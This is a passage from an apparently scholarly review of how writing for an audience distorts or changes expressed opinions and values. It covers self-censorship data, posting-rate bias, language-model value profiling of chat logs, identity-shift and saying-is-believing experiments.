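The gap also affects automatic text analysis, because annotators, who are readers themselves, supplied the labels for the outrage classifier. If readers typically overestimate outrage by 0.6 points, a classifier that reproduced their judgements perfectly would make the same error. Labels from authors might correct this, but collecting more from readers would not.

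### Toning down, playing up and keeping quiet

Morales and Samahita's distinction between expressing a different view and expressing none matters more on a platform than in a questionnaire. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviours in *Silence and Noise*, surveying 390 American social media users and interviewing 20 of them.

On average, the participants agreed that what they say on social media differs from what they privately believe, and that they hold back or adjust their opinions there. About 29% reported the opposite, amplifying their views. This figure is rough because Wang and colleagues averaged each person's agreement with three statements, only one of which mentions amplifying. The other two are about expecting support from one's connections and feeling that those connections reinforce one's opinions.

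The survey also covered six specific issues, including immigration, COVID-19 vaccination and ChatGPT. For each, participants gave their private opinion and picked the post they were most inclined to share. Wang and colleagues analysed the decision to stay silent separately from the gap between participants' private opinions and the posts they picked.

People were more likely to stay silent when they thought fewer of their connections agreed with them. Each one-unit increase on the study's scale of perceived support was associated with about a third lower odds of silence. Among those who would post, people who perceived less support also reported a larger gap between what they thought and what they would share, although this link was weaker.

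Among people who posted equally often, those with more connections were more likely to stay silent. But people with more connections also posted more often, and frequent posters stayed silent less. Wang and colleagues put the first effect at 0.19 and the second at −0.18 in their model, so the two almost cancel out, and having many connections is by itself a poor sign that somebody is holding back.

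The wish to fit in can make a post milder or stronger than its writer's view. One survey participant, afraid of being called antisemitic, posted milder statements about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire. One interviewee had posted strong support for Black Lives Matter because his friends expected it, although he had no strong opinion. A model that discounted the strength of every post on a heated topic would estimate the interviewee's view more accurately but the survey participant's less accurately. Human readers also have trouble detecting such changes. Another interviewee said she wouldn't really know if somebody were moderating their opinion, because she would take the post at face value.

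All of this is self-reported, and participants said which post they would share but did not share it. The questionnaire included no posts opposing a participant's private opinion, so it could not detect anyone who says the opposite of what they think. The participants were paid volunteers, and half were Democrats.

### Typed and then abandoned

In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013), working at Facebook, recorded when people started to write something and didn't post it, rather than relying on what people remembered. They followed 3.9 million users in the United States and Britain for 17 days in July 2012. They counted text as self-censored if someone typed at least five characters and shared nothing within ten minutes.

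By that rule, 71% of users censored themselves at least once. They abandoned 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments. They abandoned posts to groups (38%) and status updates (34%) most often, and posts to a friend's page (25%) less often.

Das and Kramer recorded that users had typed something but not what they typed, so nobody can tell from their data which opinions or values went unposted. A diary study of 18 Facebook users, which they cite, found that people held back to avoid arguments or offence, but also to avoid boring their friends. Das and Kramer's measure also counted people who stopped because of an interruption, such as a phone call, and missed thoughts that people dropped before typing, so the true rate of self-censorship could be lower or higher than theirs.

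People whose friends differed more in politics and age abandoned fewer posts, contrary to the study's prediction and to what the idea of context collapse suggests. Perhaps a mixed audience makes people less nervous than one might think, or perhaps people with such an audience drop risky thoughts before they begin to type.

### How a silent half disappears

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 500 hold view A and 500 hold the opposing view B. If 60% of those who hold A post about it, but only 20% of those who hold B do, then 300 people post in favor of A and 100 in favor of B. Three quarters of the people who post hold A, even though the users are evenly divided and nobody has lied.

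The general rule is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of people on one side for each person on the other:

odds among those who post = odds among all users × (posting rate of A ÷ posting rate of B)

Here the odds among all users are 1 to 1, and the posting rates differ by a factor of 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the odds among those who post are 3 to 1.

Collecting more posts doesn't help, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of users. With a million users, 300,000 people would post A and 100,000 would post B, so A's share would still be three quarters. If those who post are treated as a random sample of users, the margin of error shrinks from about 4 percentage points with 400 people to about a tenth of a point with 400,000, and a researcher with more data would become more confident of the same wrong answer. Counting posts instead of people can increase the error. If each A supporter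 who posted wrote ten posts and each B supporter who posted wrote one, 97% of the posts would support A.

A researcher who knew both posting rates could divide by 3 and recover the even split, but the posts do not contain the rates. A quite different population would produce the same posts:

| | Users who hold A | Users who hold B | Posting rate, A | Posting rate, B | People posting A | People posting B |
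|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided, B keeps quiet | 500 | 500 | 60% | 20% | 300 | 100 |
| Mostly A, both equally open | 750 | 250 | 40% | 40% | 300 | 100 |

If the posts on these two platforms are the same, researchers can't tell the platforms apart by analyzing the text and have to ask the people who didn't post.

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) asked active members of r/politics, a large Reddit forum for sharing news articles, about their politics. Only 58.6% said they were liberal, while 74.4% of the links on the forum leaned liberal. This gap would appear if liberal members shared about twice as many links per head as everybody else. Silence is only one possible reason for the gap, because the forum accepts links only from approved news outlets, and an outlet's leaning isn't always that of the person who links to it.

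In one survey, members of twelve political forums rated how likely they would be to comment on subjects such as abortion and affirmative action. People who thought most of the forum agreed with them said they would probably comment about half the time, compared with 28% of the time for those who thought they were in the minority. The sample was small, with 439 answers from 58 people, and the comments were hypothetical.

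This pattern fits what the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the spiral of silence. People who believe they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more of them. In the example, B supporters see that only a quarter of those posting agree with them. If half of the 100 who had been posting then stop, A's share rises from 75% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind. Zhao and colleagues measured willingness at one point in time, so they observed people keeping quiet but not whether that led others to do the same.

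They found that some of the missing opinions turn up in votes on Reddit, where members can vote for comments anonymously. For about half of the minority views that people would not post, they would vote for someone else's comment expressing the same view. Votes could therefore help a researcher estimate how many members hold a view, but they can't help profile a particular member because they are anonymous.

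### The gaps in one person's profile

The same arithmetic applies to a single person, with topics in place of people. Suppose Marit has 100 thoughts in a year that she could post, and that how often she thinks about a topic is a fair guide to how much it matters to her.

| Value behind the thought | Thoughts in a year | Share she posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Benevolence | 30 | 60% | 18 |
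| Self-direction | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Tradition | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Security comes first in her thoughts, but only 2 of her 31 posts (6%) are about it, while 18 (58%) are about benevolence. Ten years of posts at the same rate would include 20 on security and 180 on benevolence, so the proportions would not change.

If a model somehow had data showing that she posts only one in twenty of her thoughts about security, it could multiply the number of those posts by twenty and get back to 40. But one more post about her savings that year would raise the estimate from 40 to 60. If she never wrote about money at all, there would be nothing to multiply, and the model would need other evidence, such as what she says in private or what she does with her salary.

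Comparisons between people can stay accurate despite this kind of silence, but only if everyone is equally reluctant to post. If all users posted one in twenty of their thoughts about money, those who worried most about it would still tend to post most about it. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reluctance varies with how much support people expect, and some of their interviewees said that anonymity makes it easier to speak. Suppose Marit has forty thoughts about money and posts one in twenty of them, while Jonas has only twenty but posts half of them under a pseudonym. He will publish ten posts on the subject and she will publish two. A model that relies on the posts would rank him well above her on security, although he should rank below her.

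Users don't always leave the same values unsaid, so a model can't apply one standard correction. Wang and colleagues found that people were less willing to post their true opinions on the subjects they considered most divisive, such as politics and social justice, but one subject can involve several values. A post about immigration, for example, can express security, universalism or tradition. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, whether people would speak depended on whether they thought the forum agreed with them, and 42 of the 58 participants held at least one view they believed to be in the minority. Somebody who keeps quiet about religion in one forum may discuss it freely in another where most members share their faith. A model with posts from only the first forum could easily underestimate how much tradition matters to that person.

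## One person's chats with different people

Comparing what one person writes to several readers can show whether they express different values to each. Braghieri assigned audiences at random but observed each student with only one. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 18 people's existing chats with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups, and used a language model to infer a separate value profile from each chat. This let them compare the same person across relationships, but the participants had chosen whom to talk to and what to talk about.

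Koo and colleagues call the values a person expresses within one relationship "demonstrated values". In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), the usual questionnaire for Schwartz's values, people rate how much they resemble briefly described characters. Each person gets a single profile, so the PVQ can't show that someone argues for her own judgement with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same issue.

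### From a chat log to a profile

Participants exported their chats from platforms such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Each file held the messages with one person or group and counted as one relationship. The system splits a file into conversations wherever more than two hours pass between messages. In pilot tests, cutoffs under one hour split continuous exchanges, while cutoffs over four hours merged conversations about different things. The exact cutoff matters little, because when the researchers split three of one author's chat logs again with cutoffs from half an hour to twelve hours, the new profiles correlated with the two-hour profiles at about 0.99 or higher.

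The language model Gemma 3-27B then rates how strongly the participant expresses each of the ten values in each conversation, from 1 (rejects the value or acts against it) to 5 (strongly demonstrates it). If the conversation contains no evidence either way, the model outputs "no data".

That last option should stop the model from treating silence as indifference, but Gemma didn't use it reliably. In early tests on the researchers' own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2, a larger model. GPT-5.2 had found no data in more than two thirds of the cases that Gemma rated 1. Clearer instructions reduced Gemma's share of 1s to 20%. Koo and colleagues considered quite a few of the remaining 1s defensible, but some probably still reflect silence rather than rejection.

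The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much a conversation reveals about the participant's values in general and one for how much evidence supports each rating. These determine the rating's weight:

*w* = [(1 − *α*) + *α* × *I*/100] × *C*/100

Here *I* is the score for how revealing the conversation is, *C* is the confidence in the rating, and *α* sets how much *I* matters. The researchers set *α* to 0.80 because pilot participants recognised themselves better in the resulting profiles. A value's profile score is the weighted average of its ratings.

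Suppose Marit has three conversations with her sister:

| Conversation | Benevolence rating | *I* | *C* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking after their father following an operation | 5 | 75 | 90 | (0.2 + 0.6) × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Refusing to lend her sister the car | 2 | 25 | 50 | (0.2 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Arranging when to meet | no data | 10 | 0 | left out |

Her benevolence score with her sister is

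(0.72 × 5 + 0.20 × 2) ÷ (0.72 + 0.20) = 4.35

A plain average of the two ratings would be 3.5.

The average leaves out conversations without data, so it measures how strongly Marit expresses a value when it comes up, not how often it comes up. If she mentioned tradition once in two years, but with great warmth, it could score 5 and rank above benevolence. In the study's chats, the model rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but universalism in only 21% and tradition in 18%.

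### Telling relationships apart

The 18 participants, most of them students, each contributed three to seven chat logs, for a total of 79. Koo and colleagues first tested whether they could use a conversation's value ratings to identify which relationship it came from. For each participant, they averaged the ratings from 70% of the conversations in each log. They then matched held-back conversations to the log whose average each one most resembled.

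The matches were right 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% for random guessing, and results beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The profiles therefore differ systematically between relationships. However, a single conversation is still a poor guide, since nearly two thirds of the matches were wrong.

The second test compared the system's output with participants' own judgments. Before seeing their profiles, participants rated their agreement with up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement towards my adviser than towards my friends." They tended to agree more strongly with the direction of a difference when the system had inferred a larger one. Excluding neutral answers, they chose the same direction as the system 71.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

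The researchers chose statements from the comparisons where the system found the largest differences. A person with four chat logs had six pairs of logs to compare on ten values, which makes 60 possible comparisons, but answered questions about at most ten. Koo and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of small differences in how they come across, so a disagreement about one would not show whether the person or the system was wrong. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the 71.2% agreement applies to the largest differences. Agreement across all possible comparisons would probably be lower.

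Participants and the model could also agree because they share assumptions about relationships. Even without reading any messages, most people would guess that a student shows more achievement to an adviser than to a friend. To test this, strangers could answer the same statements knowing only who the other person was. If the strangers matched the model nearly as often as the participants did, the 71.2% would be weak evidence that the model had detected anything specific to the individual.

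As a third check, Koo and colleagues tested whether the ratings followed Schwartz's circle, and they did. Neighbouring values tended to rise together within a conversation (an average correlation of 0.26), and opposite values tended to move apart (−0.17). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could have reproduced the circle partly from the theory rather than from the messages. The researchers had prompted it to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it rated all ten values in one response. No human annotators checked the ratings, because they would have had to read private messages.

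### What else differs between two chats

Two chat logs differ in many ways besides who is expected to read them, and any of these could produce different profiles.

The simplest explanation is the topic. One participant scored high on achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning, completing video games as fast as possible. He attributed the score to what the group talked about. Almost anyone would talk about achievement in a group like that.

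Topic can create a large difference even if a person speaks in exactly the same way to everybody. Suppose that Marit's achievement rating is always 4 when she discusses work and always 2 when she discusses family:

| Chat with | Conversations about work | Conversations about family | Average achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | 80% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Her sister | 20% | 80% | 2.4 |

The two profiles differ by 1.2 points, even though she adjusts nothing for either reader. The matching test would also succeed here, because a held-back conversation about work would usually be with the manager.

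*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that what people are doing affects which values matter to them at that moment. For a week, 374 people in Poland received seven prompts a day asking what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. When people rated a value as unusually important while watching television, it was hedonism in 49% of cases. For individual schoolwork it was achievement in 43%, and for travelling in a vehicle it was security in 44%. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, a paper on the same 374 people, reports that their momentary priorities differed substantially from their general ones. If priorities shift this much with activity, a person could express different values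 in two chats without trying to impress anyone.

Comparing only conversations on the same topic would remove the false difference in Marit's case, but it could also remove a real one. If she never mentions her savings to her sister because her sister is in debt, she has chosen the topic to suit the reader. A chat log records who raised a subject, which might help separate the two cases, but Koo and colleagues did not use this information.

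Roles raise a similar problem. One participant uploaded chats from two group projects with similar classmates. His power score was higher and his benevolence score lower in the project he led than in the one where he was an ordinary member. He attributed the difference to what each project required of him. He was mostly handing out tasks in the chat for the project he led, but someone who read only that chat might have thought him domineering.

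People's values also change over time. Another participant's universalism rose over several years of chatting with the same friends, as her politics moved to the left after she started college. If one of a person's chats ended before such a change and another began after it, the two chats' profiles would differ because the person had changed.

Finally, the model reads both sides of a conversation, because the other person's messages help make sense of the participant's. Koo and colleagues instructed it to rate only the participant. But if Marit's sister writes three paragraphs on the duty to look after one's parents and Marit answers "yes, true", Marit's score may partly reflect her sister's conviction. The researchers did not test this step separately, so nobody knows how often this happens.

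The other person can also influence what the participant actually writes. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied one-on-one debates on a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. When someone was persuaded, the two people's expressed values moved closer together during the debate, though the persuaders did not need to stray far from their usual patterns. *Look Who's Talking* (2019) found a similar trend in language style. People's messages grew more like their partners' over roughly the first 3,000 messages, then the trend levelled off. Style can converge even when values don't, and a model that infers values from wording could confuse the two.

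Some of the differences in *Value Faces* probably come from participants adjusting to their readers. One participant linked her lower self-direction score to how often she apologised in her messages, and said she might check for this the next time she wrote to her parents. But another said he had written his messages without thinking about how he came across, and only saw the differences when he looked back.

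### The same person in different roles

Other researchers have asked people directly about their values in different parts of their lives. For *One and Not the Same* (2012), Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo gave anonymous questionnaires to adolescents in Israel and Germany. Each adolescent rated how important it was to be polite, ambitious, helpful and so on "as a family member", "as a student" and "as an Israeli" or "as a German".

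Among 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany, those who rated a value higher than their peers did in one role tended to do so in other roles. The correlations were moderate, averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. The ratings themselves changed more predictably between roles. Earlier work by Daniel and Knafo had found that young people stress achievement as students, and conformity, tradition and benevolence as family members. Roles can therefore change which values people call important, even on an anonymous form.

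People's rank order on a value did not always hold across roles. Among adolescents from immigrant families in Germany, the importance they gave to self-direction and conformity as members of their ethnic group correlated negatively with the importance they gave to the same values in other roles. Those who valued independence more than their peers did at school tended to value it less than their peers did within their ethnic group. Averaging the two roles would make many of them look typical on independence, even though they valued it unusually highly in one role and unusually little in the other.

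### Profiles and questionnaires

Koo and colleagues' participants filled in the PVQ before seeing their profiles, so the researchers could have directly compared the values participants claimed with those they expressed to each person. They did not report a correlation between the two, only what participants noticed themselves. One said that the chat from his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire, and thought this was because it covered so much of his life. Another valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. A correlation based on 18 participants would have been imprecise, but it would still help to show whether chats in some kinds of relationship match the questionnaire more closely than others.

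Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared the values 20 people expressed in chats with their own questionnaire answers. In the study, they chatted only with a chatbot, about their daily lives, over several weeks. A language model then read each person's chats and answered a 57-question version of the PVQ on their behalf. Its scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 63.6% of its answers fell within one point of theirs, compared with the 44% expected if both had answered at random. Shown unlabelled charts of both sets of scores, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own answers.

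Many of the errors arose because people had not discussed the relevant topic with the chatbot. One participant rated the stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree that he didn't really think about it. Yun and colleagues regard this as a case where a fluent explanation persuaded someone that he lacked a value he may well hold. This also makes participants' reactions hard to use as a benchmark, since a person who has seen the model's answer can no longer check it independently. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem in their statement test by collecting the answers first.

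### One profile or several

Koo and colleagues hold that none of a person's profiles is more authentic than the others, even if one matches the questionnaire. They treat what someone expresses in a chat as a fact about how that person handles that relationship, not as a distorted measurement of a hidden set of values.

Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012) suggest in *Value Differentiation in Adolescence* that someone whose values differ between home and school may see both sets as part of their true self, or may feel that one is forced on them. So two people with identical value profiles could feel quite differently about them, and their chat logs might not show it.

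Refusing to rank the profiles makes sense for a tool meant to help people reflect on themselves, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to predict what Marit will do. Her chats with her sister might predict her donations better than her chats with her manager do. Koo and colleagues measured no behaviour, so their study can't show which relationships would be most useful for predicting it.

Their results do count against pooling all of a person's text regardless of whom it was for. Suppose Marit's achievement score is 4.5 in 180 conversations with colleagues and 2 in 20 conversations with her sister. If every conversation counts equally, her overall score is 4.25. If she started phoning her colleagues and wrote to them only 20 times, it would fall to 3.25, although she values achievement as much as before. This could happen in practice, since one participant texted his friends but called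 his father about anything important. The same problem can affect *Value Faces* where it describes groups of a person's relationships as higher or lower than their "baseline" on a value, because the baseline is an average over the chats the person chose to upload.

Some systems that give chatbots a long-term memory build one description per user. The instructions for writing a user's profile in *Learning User-Aware Recall (2026)* specify three to five sentences on stable traits, combined across topics into "a coherent narrative". A user who is deferential at home and assertive at work might be described as moderately assertive, which would be wrong in both settings. *MemConflict (2026)*, a test for memory systems, instead gives its simulated users some preferences that hold only under certain conditions, and keeps these separate from fixed facts about them. A value profile could do the same,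 recording that Marit stresses achievement with colleagues and leaving open whether she does so elsewhere.

However, separate profiles need more text. If ratings typically vary by one point around their average, ten equally weighted conversations give a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, while a hundred give 0.2. For a value like tradition, which the model could rate in only 18% of conversations, even a hundred conversations with one person would leave a margin of nearly half a point. A difference between Marit's profile with her manager and her profile with her sister would have to be fairly large before anyone could be confident it existed.

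## When writing for an audience changes the writer

Writing for an audience can also change the writer's values, which a separate profile for each relationship doesn't account for. Marit reads her own posts too, and after telling the whole office that everyone who can give should give, she may start to see herself as generous and act that way. If a model then subtracted what she had added for her colleagues, it would remove something she now believes.

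Communication researchers use the term "identity shift" for when people come to see themselves as they have presented themselves online. Experiments on identity shift mostly concern personality traits, especially extraversion, and related research concerns memories of other people. These studies can only suggest what happens to a value such as generosity.

### A blog post and a text document

For *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008), Gonzales and Hancock recruited 78 students and asked each to come across as either an extrovert or an introvert while answering four questions, on subjects such as family vacations and the most important thing they had learned in college. Two refused, which left 76. The students were supposed to draw on real experiences that fitted the trait. The cover story was that psychology graduate students were practising how to spot personality in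 self-descriptions.

Students in the private group typed their answers in a text document, saved it under a number, and understood that one graduate student would analyse it later. Students in the public group gave their name, age, major, hometown and dormitory, published their answers on a blog, and saw the post appear. An experimenter in the next room took it down immediately. Everyone then privately rated their true personality on ten scales, such as talkative to quiet. Total scores could range from 10 to 110, and higher scores meant greater extroversion.

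| Trait the student presented | Average self-rating, private document | Average self-rating, public blog |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 80.63 | 63.27 |
| Extroverted | 71.35 | 76.68 |

Among participants who wrote on a blog, those who had played extroverts rated themselves 13 points more extroverted than those who had played introverts. Among those who wrote in a private document, the extrovert group rated themselves 9 points lower than the introvert group, a difference that could be due to chance. Gonzales and Hancock concluded that people internalize a self-presentation only if they make it publicly.

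The students rated themselves only afterwards, though, so nobody knows where they started. Oddly, those who had just described themselves as introverts in private rated themselves the most extroverted of the four groups, with an average of 80.63. With about 19 students in each group, that could be chance. The public and private averages differed by 17 points for students who described themselves as introverts but only 5 for those who described themselves as extroverts, and only the first difference was statistically significant. If the private introvert group happened to be more outgoing to begin with, much of the evidence that publicity matters disappears.

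Students in the public group also had to identify themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having readers from the effect of giving one's name. Gonzales and Hancock knew this and kept both features to match an earlier face-to-face experiment by Tice.

They also found that public answers contained more words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "absolutely" (1.58% of words, against 1.19%), but using more of these words did not explain the shift. A model therefore can't infer from confident wording that writers have come to believe what they wrote.

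Some of the face-to-face evidence is stronger. In *The Impact of Self-Presentations on Self-Appraisals and Behavior*, people who had presented themselves as sociable to an interviewer later spoke sooner, more often and for longer with somebody new in a different situation. They also came to see themselves as more sociable, an effect that private reflection did not produce. Walther and Lew (2022), in *Self-transformation online through alternative presentations of self*, describe an experiment by Kelly and Rodriguez in which each participant recorded two videos, one as an introvert and one as an extrovert. The researchers deleted one in front of the participant and said they would make the other public. Participants' views of themselves shifted towards the trait shown in the remaining video. Everyone had rehearsed both traits, so rehearsal alone can't explain the result.

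### Replications and a rival explanation

Later studies disagree about whether the audience causes the writer to change. In a 2011 experiment that Walther and Lew review, people shifted more toward the trait they had presented if a reply confirmed it, whether they had written publicly or privately. Likes and shares might similarly make a post more believable to its author. But Winter, Vos and colleagues (2024), who studied opinions instead of traits, found limited effects of feedback. Negative comments tended to make people without extreme views internalize their posts less.

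*The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study in which Peña and Hill had 228 students play extroverts or introverts in a virtual classroom, either empty or full of virtual students. They found no identity shift in either condition. They had registered the study in advance and measured personality about a week beforehand, which makes it a better test in those respects than the original. Walther and Lew point out that the virtual students were static and gave no feedback, so participants may not have felt that they had an audience.

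Ueda and Yamagata (2023) raise a different challenge in *Is Self-Presentation Necessary for the Internalization of Self-Presentation?*, an article in Japanese. They asked 422 people to write a self-introduction that would make them seem extraverted or introverted, but measured their personality just before they wrote it. Both traits had already risen since a measurement 7 to 10 days earlier, and extraversion had risen more. Participants considered only extraversion desirable.

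Ueda and Yamagata suspect that self-deception explains the change. On their account, people who search their memory for flattering episodes end up with a more flattering view of themselves, even without an audience. In *Self-presentation of extraversion shifts all the Big Five personality traits* (2025), they had 89 students write an extraverted self-introduction. The students' self-ratings shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, including the four they had not been asked to present. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questionnaire twice. Their later study, *Internalization of self-presentation may not generalize to socially undesirable traits* (2026), is more convincing. They defined introversion in unflattering terms and asked 227 students to prepare to present it, and the students' self-ratings barely changed.

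The two explanations make different predictions about Marit. If public commitment causes the change, an audience could also give her an unflattering trait or an unpopular value, and writing her private note should not change her. If self-deception causes it, writing the note could make her see herself as more generous, but an audience would not lead her to adopt a value she is ashamed of. Kelly and Rodriguez's results with deleted videos are hard to explain by self-deception alone, and Ueda and Yamagata's results are hard to explain by commitment alone, so both probably happen, though how much each contributes is unclear. Walther and Lew cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) for the related effect of giving people altered avatars, but none for identity shift through writing.

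If commitment matters, it may depend on who the writer thinks the audience is. Lew and Flanagin (2024), in *Self-effects and public commitment on social media*, studied people who shared their experiences online. Participants felt more committed to what they had posted when they believed that people close to them knew about the post, but posting publicly did not by itself make them feel more committed.

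### Saying is believing

Describing someone to suit an audience can also change how the writer sees that person. In 1978 Higgins and Rholes gave participants a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be read kindly or unkindly. Participants then had to describe him to a listener, who would try to identify him. The researchers told some participants that the listener liked the man and others that the listener disliked him, and participants slanted their descriptions to match. When they later tried to recall the original essay, even two weeks afterwards, their memories had the same slant. The researchers called this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

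Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, examined when tuning a message to an audience changes the writer's own memory. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne read an essay about "Michael", whose actions could seem adventurous or reckless, and described him to "Armin". Raters scored the descriptions from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The average score was 1.00 when Armin supposedly liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. Ten minutes later, each student learned whether Armin had recognized Michael from the description, and then tried to recall the essay.

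| Feedback to the student | Recall score, Armin likes Michael | Recall score, Armin dislikes Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Armin recognized Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| Armin did not recognize Michael | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Both feedback groups had slanted their descriptions, but only the students who thought they had communicated successfully with Armin showed the same slant in their memory of Michael. Writing a slanted description was therefore not enough to change what the students remembered. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) explain the effect by shared reality, the experience of seeing something the same way as another person.

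The effect also depends on trust. In Echterhoff and colleagues' second experiment, students who wrote for a member of a group they did not belong to showed no memory bias, and the difference depended on how much they trusted their audience's judgment of people. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) had people describe someone to two audiences with opposite attitudes, and their memories shifted only toward the attitude of the audience that had identified the person. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, found that people also adjusted to a large audience when they saw it as a single group and trusted it, and that their own impressions then shifted too.

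If these findings extend to values, Marit is most likely to change her mind when she writes to an old friend, whereas she might flatter her manager all year without believing any of it. Her messages to the friend may therefore not be the safest evidence of what she thinks, even though she has less reason to impress the friend.

Higgins and Rholes found no effect when participants expected to describe the man but never did, whereas Ueda and Yamagata found an effect when participants only prepared to describe themselves. Perhaps the results differ because people preparing a self-description search a lifetime of memories for suitable examples, while people expecting to describe a stranger have only one short essay to draw on.

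People who know they are slanting a description are partly protected from being influenced by it. Echterhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Todorov in which some participants were explicitly told to suit their descriptions to the audience. Their impressions of the person they described stayed unbiased, but their memories were biased.

Several teams have reproduced the saying-is-believing effect, but a well-known related effect has replicated less well. In induced-compliance experiments, people who agree to argue against their own opinion are expected to move towards the position they argued. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce this shift, so one shouldn't assume that people come to believe whatever they write.

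### When an exaggeration comes true

Suppose Marit holds benevolence at 4 and writes a post that expresses it at 5. If she then takes on part of what she added, her value afterwards is

*v* + *k* × *a*

where *v* is the value she held before writing, *a* is what she added for her readers, and *k* is the share of the addition she comes to hold, from 0 to 1. With *k* = 0.6, she now holds benevolence at 4.6. A model that subtracts the full point gets 4, which was right before she posted and is now 0.6 too low. It should subtract only (1 − *k*) × *a*, or 0.4. If *k* is 1, the post has become accurate and any correction makes the estimate worse.

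*k* can't be worked out from the post, and the experiments on traits and memories don't give a figure for values. A private questionnaire could help, but the result depends on when Marit fills it in. Her post will look exaggerated by a full point if she does so before posting, but by only 0.4 if she does so afterwards. The smaller figure understates how much she exaggerated when she posted, but it is the right correction for what she values now.

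How long a shift lasts also matters. Gonzales and Hancock's students rated themselves right after writing, and the researchers then tried to reverse any change by having them recall times they had behaved in the opposite way. Walther and Lew found little evidence on how long such changes last. If Marit's extra 0.6 fades within a week, subtracting the full point becomes correct again.

### The private self or the one a person stands behind

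Even if we could measure all this, we would still have to decide which self a model should estimate. One answer is what people do and say when nobody is watching. With no approval to win, they have one less reason to act against their own goals, which is why democracies use secret ballots. A gay teenager in a strict religious village might tell the congregation that he believes in traditional marriage. If a model took his public position as his values, the congregation would be deciding what he values. Identity shift makes this worse, since enough pressure might get him to half believe what he said. The model's estimate would then seem more accurate because the pressure had worked.

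The other answer is that people's real values are the ones they are willing to defend in public. What they do alone reflects hunger, tiredness and habit as well as their values. A man who tells his friends that he has stopped drinking is asking them to hold him to it, and if he drinks alone one night, he would not accept that this showed what he really values. Others can also ask for reasons when someone speaks publicly, so a position that someone keeps defending has at least met some objections. On this view the teenager's statement doesn't count, because he would drop it if dissent became safe.

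I don't think that reply fully works, because finding out what he would say if dissent were safe means going back to private evidence.

The private view has a similar weakness, because Marit may be performing for herself even in her note. People also seek the approval of groups they identify with, as Greenwald points out, and they can do that alone. Her behavior when alone may also reflect what she has already told others, as it did for the people who became more talkative after presenting themselves as sociable.

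Suppose Jonas tells his friends in January that he has given up meat because of how farms treat animals. Over the next three months he eats 40 dinners alone, 10 of them with meat. After one of those 10, he writes on his phone that a burger now and then hurts nobody. In April he buys a sandwich at an empty station, and later he votes in an anonymous staff ballot on whether the canteen should stop serving meat.

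| What the model aims at | Unseen choice: the sandwich | Unseen judgment: the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| What Jonas does and says unobserved | Meat, with a chance of about 1 in 4 | Probably against a meat-free canteen |
| What Jonas stands behind in public | Vegetarian | For a meat-free canteen |

Jonas could easily buy the ham sandwich and still vote for the meat-free canteen. In that case, what he ate at dinner alone would have predicted his purchase better than his announcement did, though the announcement would have been the better predictor of his vote.

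The vote is also better evidence of whether he meant what he told his friends. Eating a ham sandwich could mean either that he was insincere or that he has a weak will. But a vote to give up meat at lunch, a sacrifice that earns him no credit, is hard to explain unless he cares about the animals. A vote against is less conclusive, since he may just think that colleagues should choose their own lunch.

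A model that dismissed the January announcement as a performance for Jonas's friends would have predicted the wrong vote and missed a value he holds. Taking the announcement at face value would have made its prediction about the sandwich too confident. The model would do better to estimate separately what Jonas tends to do alone and what he thinks he ought to do, and to use his lapses mainly as evidence of the first.

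## Facebook profiles and text messages compared with the people who wrote them

Researchers who compare online profiles with the people behind them often find the profiles fairly accurate, despite the reasons given in previous sections to distrust what people write for an audience. Most of these comparisons concern personality, mood or facts such as height, so they provide only indirect evidence about values.

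### What strangers learn from a profile

In a 2010 study of 236 people aged 17 to 22, Mitja Back, Sam Gosling and their colleagues tested two ideas about social network profiles. One was that people use profiles to show an ideal self, so a stranger who reads one should see the person its owner would like to be. The other was that profiles are just another part of social life, so the stranger should see roughly what the owner is like, partly because friends comment on a profile and would notice a false one.

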